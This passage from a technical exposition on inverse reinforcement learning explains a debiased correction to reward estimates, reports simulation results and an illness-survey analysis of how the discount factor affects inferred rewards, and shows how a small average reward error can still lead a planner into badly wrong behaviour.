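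The correction uses data not used in the first stage. Suppose the smoothed estimate of the probability that people take the path is 70%, and the true probability is 73%. The estimated log-probability is ln 0.70 = −0.357 and the true one is −0.315, so the error is −0.042. In the new data, people take the path 3 percentage points more often than predicted. Near 0.70, a small change in a probability changes its logarithm by about 1/0.70 times as much, so the learner adds 0.03/0.70 = 0.043. This gives −0.314, which is off by about 0.001.

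With one junction and plenty of data, the learner could use the 73% directly. The correction helps when there are too many states to count the choices made in each. The learner then averages the prediction errors over all the recorded steps, weighting each error by how much it affects the final answer. It does the same with the differences between predicted and actual next states.

The weights are also estimated, but their error affects the result only when multiplied by the first-stage error. The remaining error is roughly that product plus the square of the first-stage error. If the weights and the first stage are each off by about 10%, both terms are about 1%. A flexible method whose error shrinks slowly as data grow, such as a neural network, can therefore still give a precise final estimate.

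Van der Laan and colleagues ran simulations with four actions and two continuous state variables. They estimated the value of a fixed policy and the value obtained by a person who chooses again from a different set of options. The table gives the average error over 300 repetitions.

| Recorded sequences | Fixed policy, uncorrected | Fixed policy, corrected | New choices, uncorrected | New choices, corrected |
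|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.115 | −0.028 |
| 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.083 | −0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.064 | −0.009 |

For the fixed policy, the uncorrected error grew with more data, while the corrected error shrank. With 10,000 sequences, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 97.0% of the time for the fixed policy and 94.3% for the new choices. With less data, the intervals were slightly too narrow, containing the true value 90 to 94% of the time.

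The correction removes estimation errors but doesn't fix wrong assumptions. If the demonstrator believes a false rumour or doesn't follow the choice rule, the correction gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. It also treats the discount factor as known. Van der Laan and colleagues show what this assumption can hide in an analysis of 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 American survey. Each day, employed people chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The anchor sets the reward for working without seeing a doctor to 0.

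| Choice on the first day of illness | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home, no doctor | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Stay home, see a doctor | −1.56 | −1.09 | −0.40 |
| Work, see a doctor | −1.51 | −1.32 | −1.05 |

The inferred reward for a day at home is nearly five times as large with a discount factor of 0.99 as with 0.90, although the confidence intervals overlap. This difference is much less severe than the reversals in Skalse and Abate's theorems, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how much people value a day off. The estimated change in total value if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days stayed between 0.38 and 0.41. That comparison keeps the discount factor and the effects of actions fixed, so most of what people's choices leave undetermined does not affect it.

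### From a small average error to bad behaviour

The bound of 2e/(1 − γ) on a planner's loss uses the largest reward error anywhere. Developers usually measure the average error on recorded data, which can be small even if the reward is badly wrong in a situation the data rarely contain. If the rarest step makes up a share p of the data, an average error of m allows an error of up to m/p at that step.

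A planner makes this worse because it maximizes the learned reward, including where that reward is high by mistake. In the three-state example with the hard-to-leave common state, the learned reward is wrong by 2 in a state that the best policy occupies for one step in 102, so its average error on data from that policy is only 0.02. The planner goes to that state and stays there, so the error occurs at almost every step.

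A low enough average reward error guarantees good behaviour if the data cover every possible step, but the requirement is strict. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires a reward error below 0.005 on every step. If the rarest step makes up one in a million steps in the data, the average error must be below 0.000000005 to ensure this.

Skalse and Abate's distance is a better guide than the average error because it doesn't depend on which situations the data contain. Suppose a planner switches from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The loss of true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance between the learned and true rewards. Some such switch always loses at least another constant times that distance, so the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small. However,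 a developer can calculate the distance only where the true reward is known, as in a simulation.

The distance also applies to only one transition model and one discount factor. Hong and colleagues point out that performance in a new environment can't be bounded if that environment could be anything, because some environments magnify the effect of even a slight difference between the learned and true rewards.
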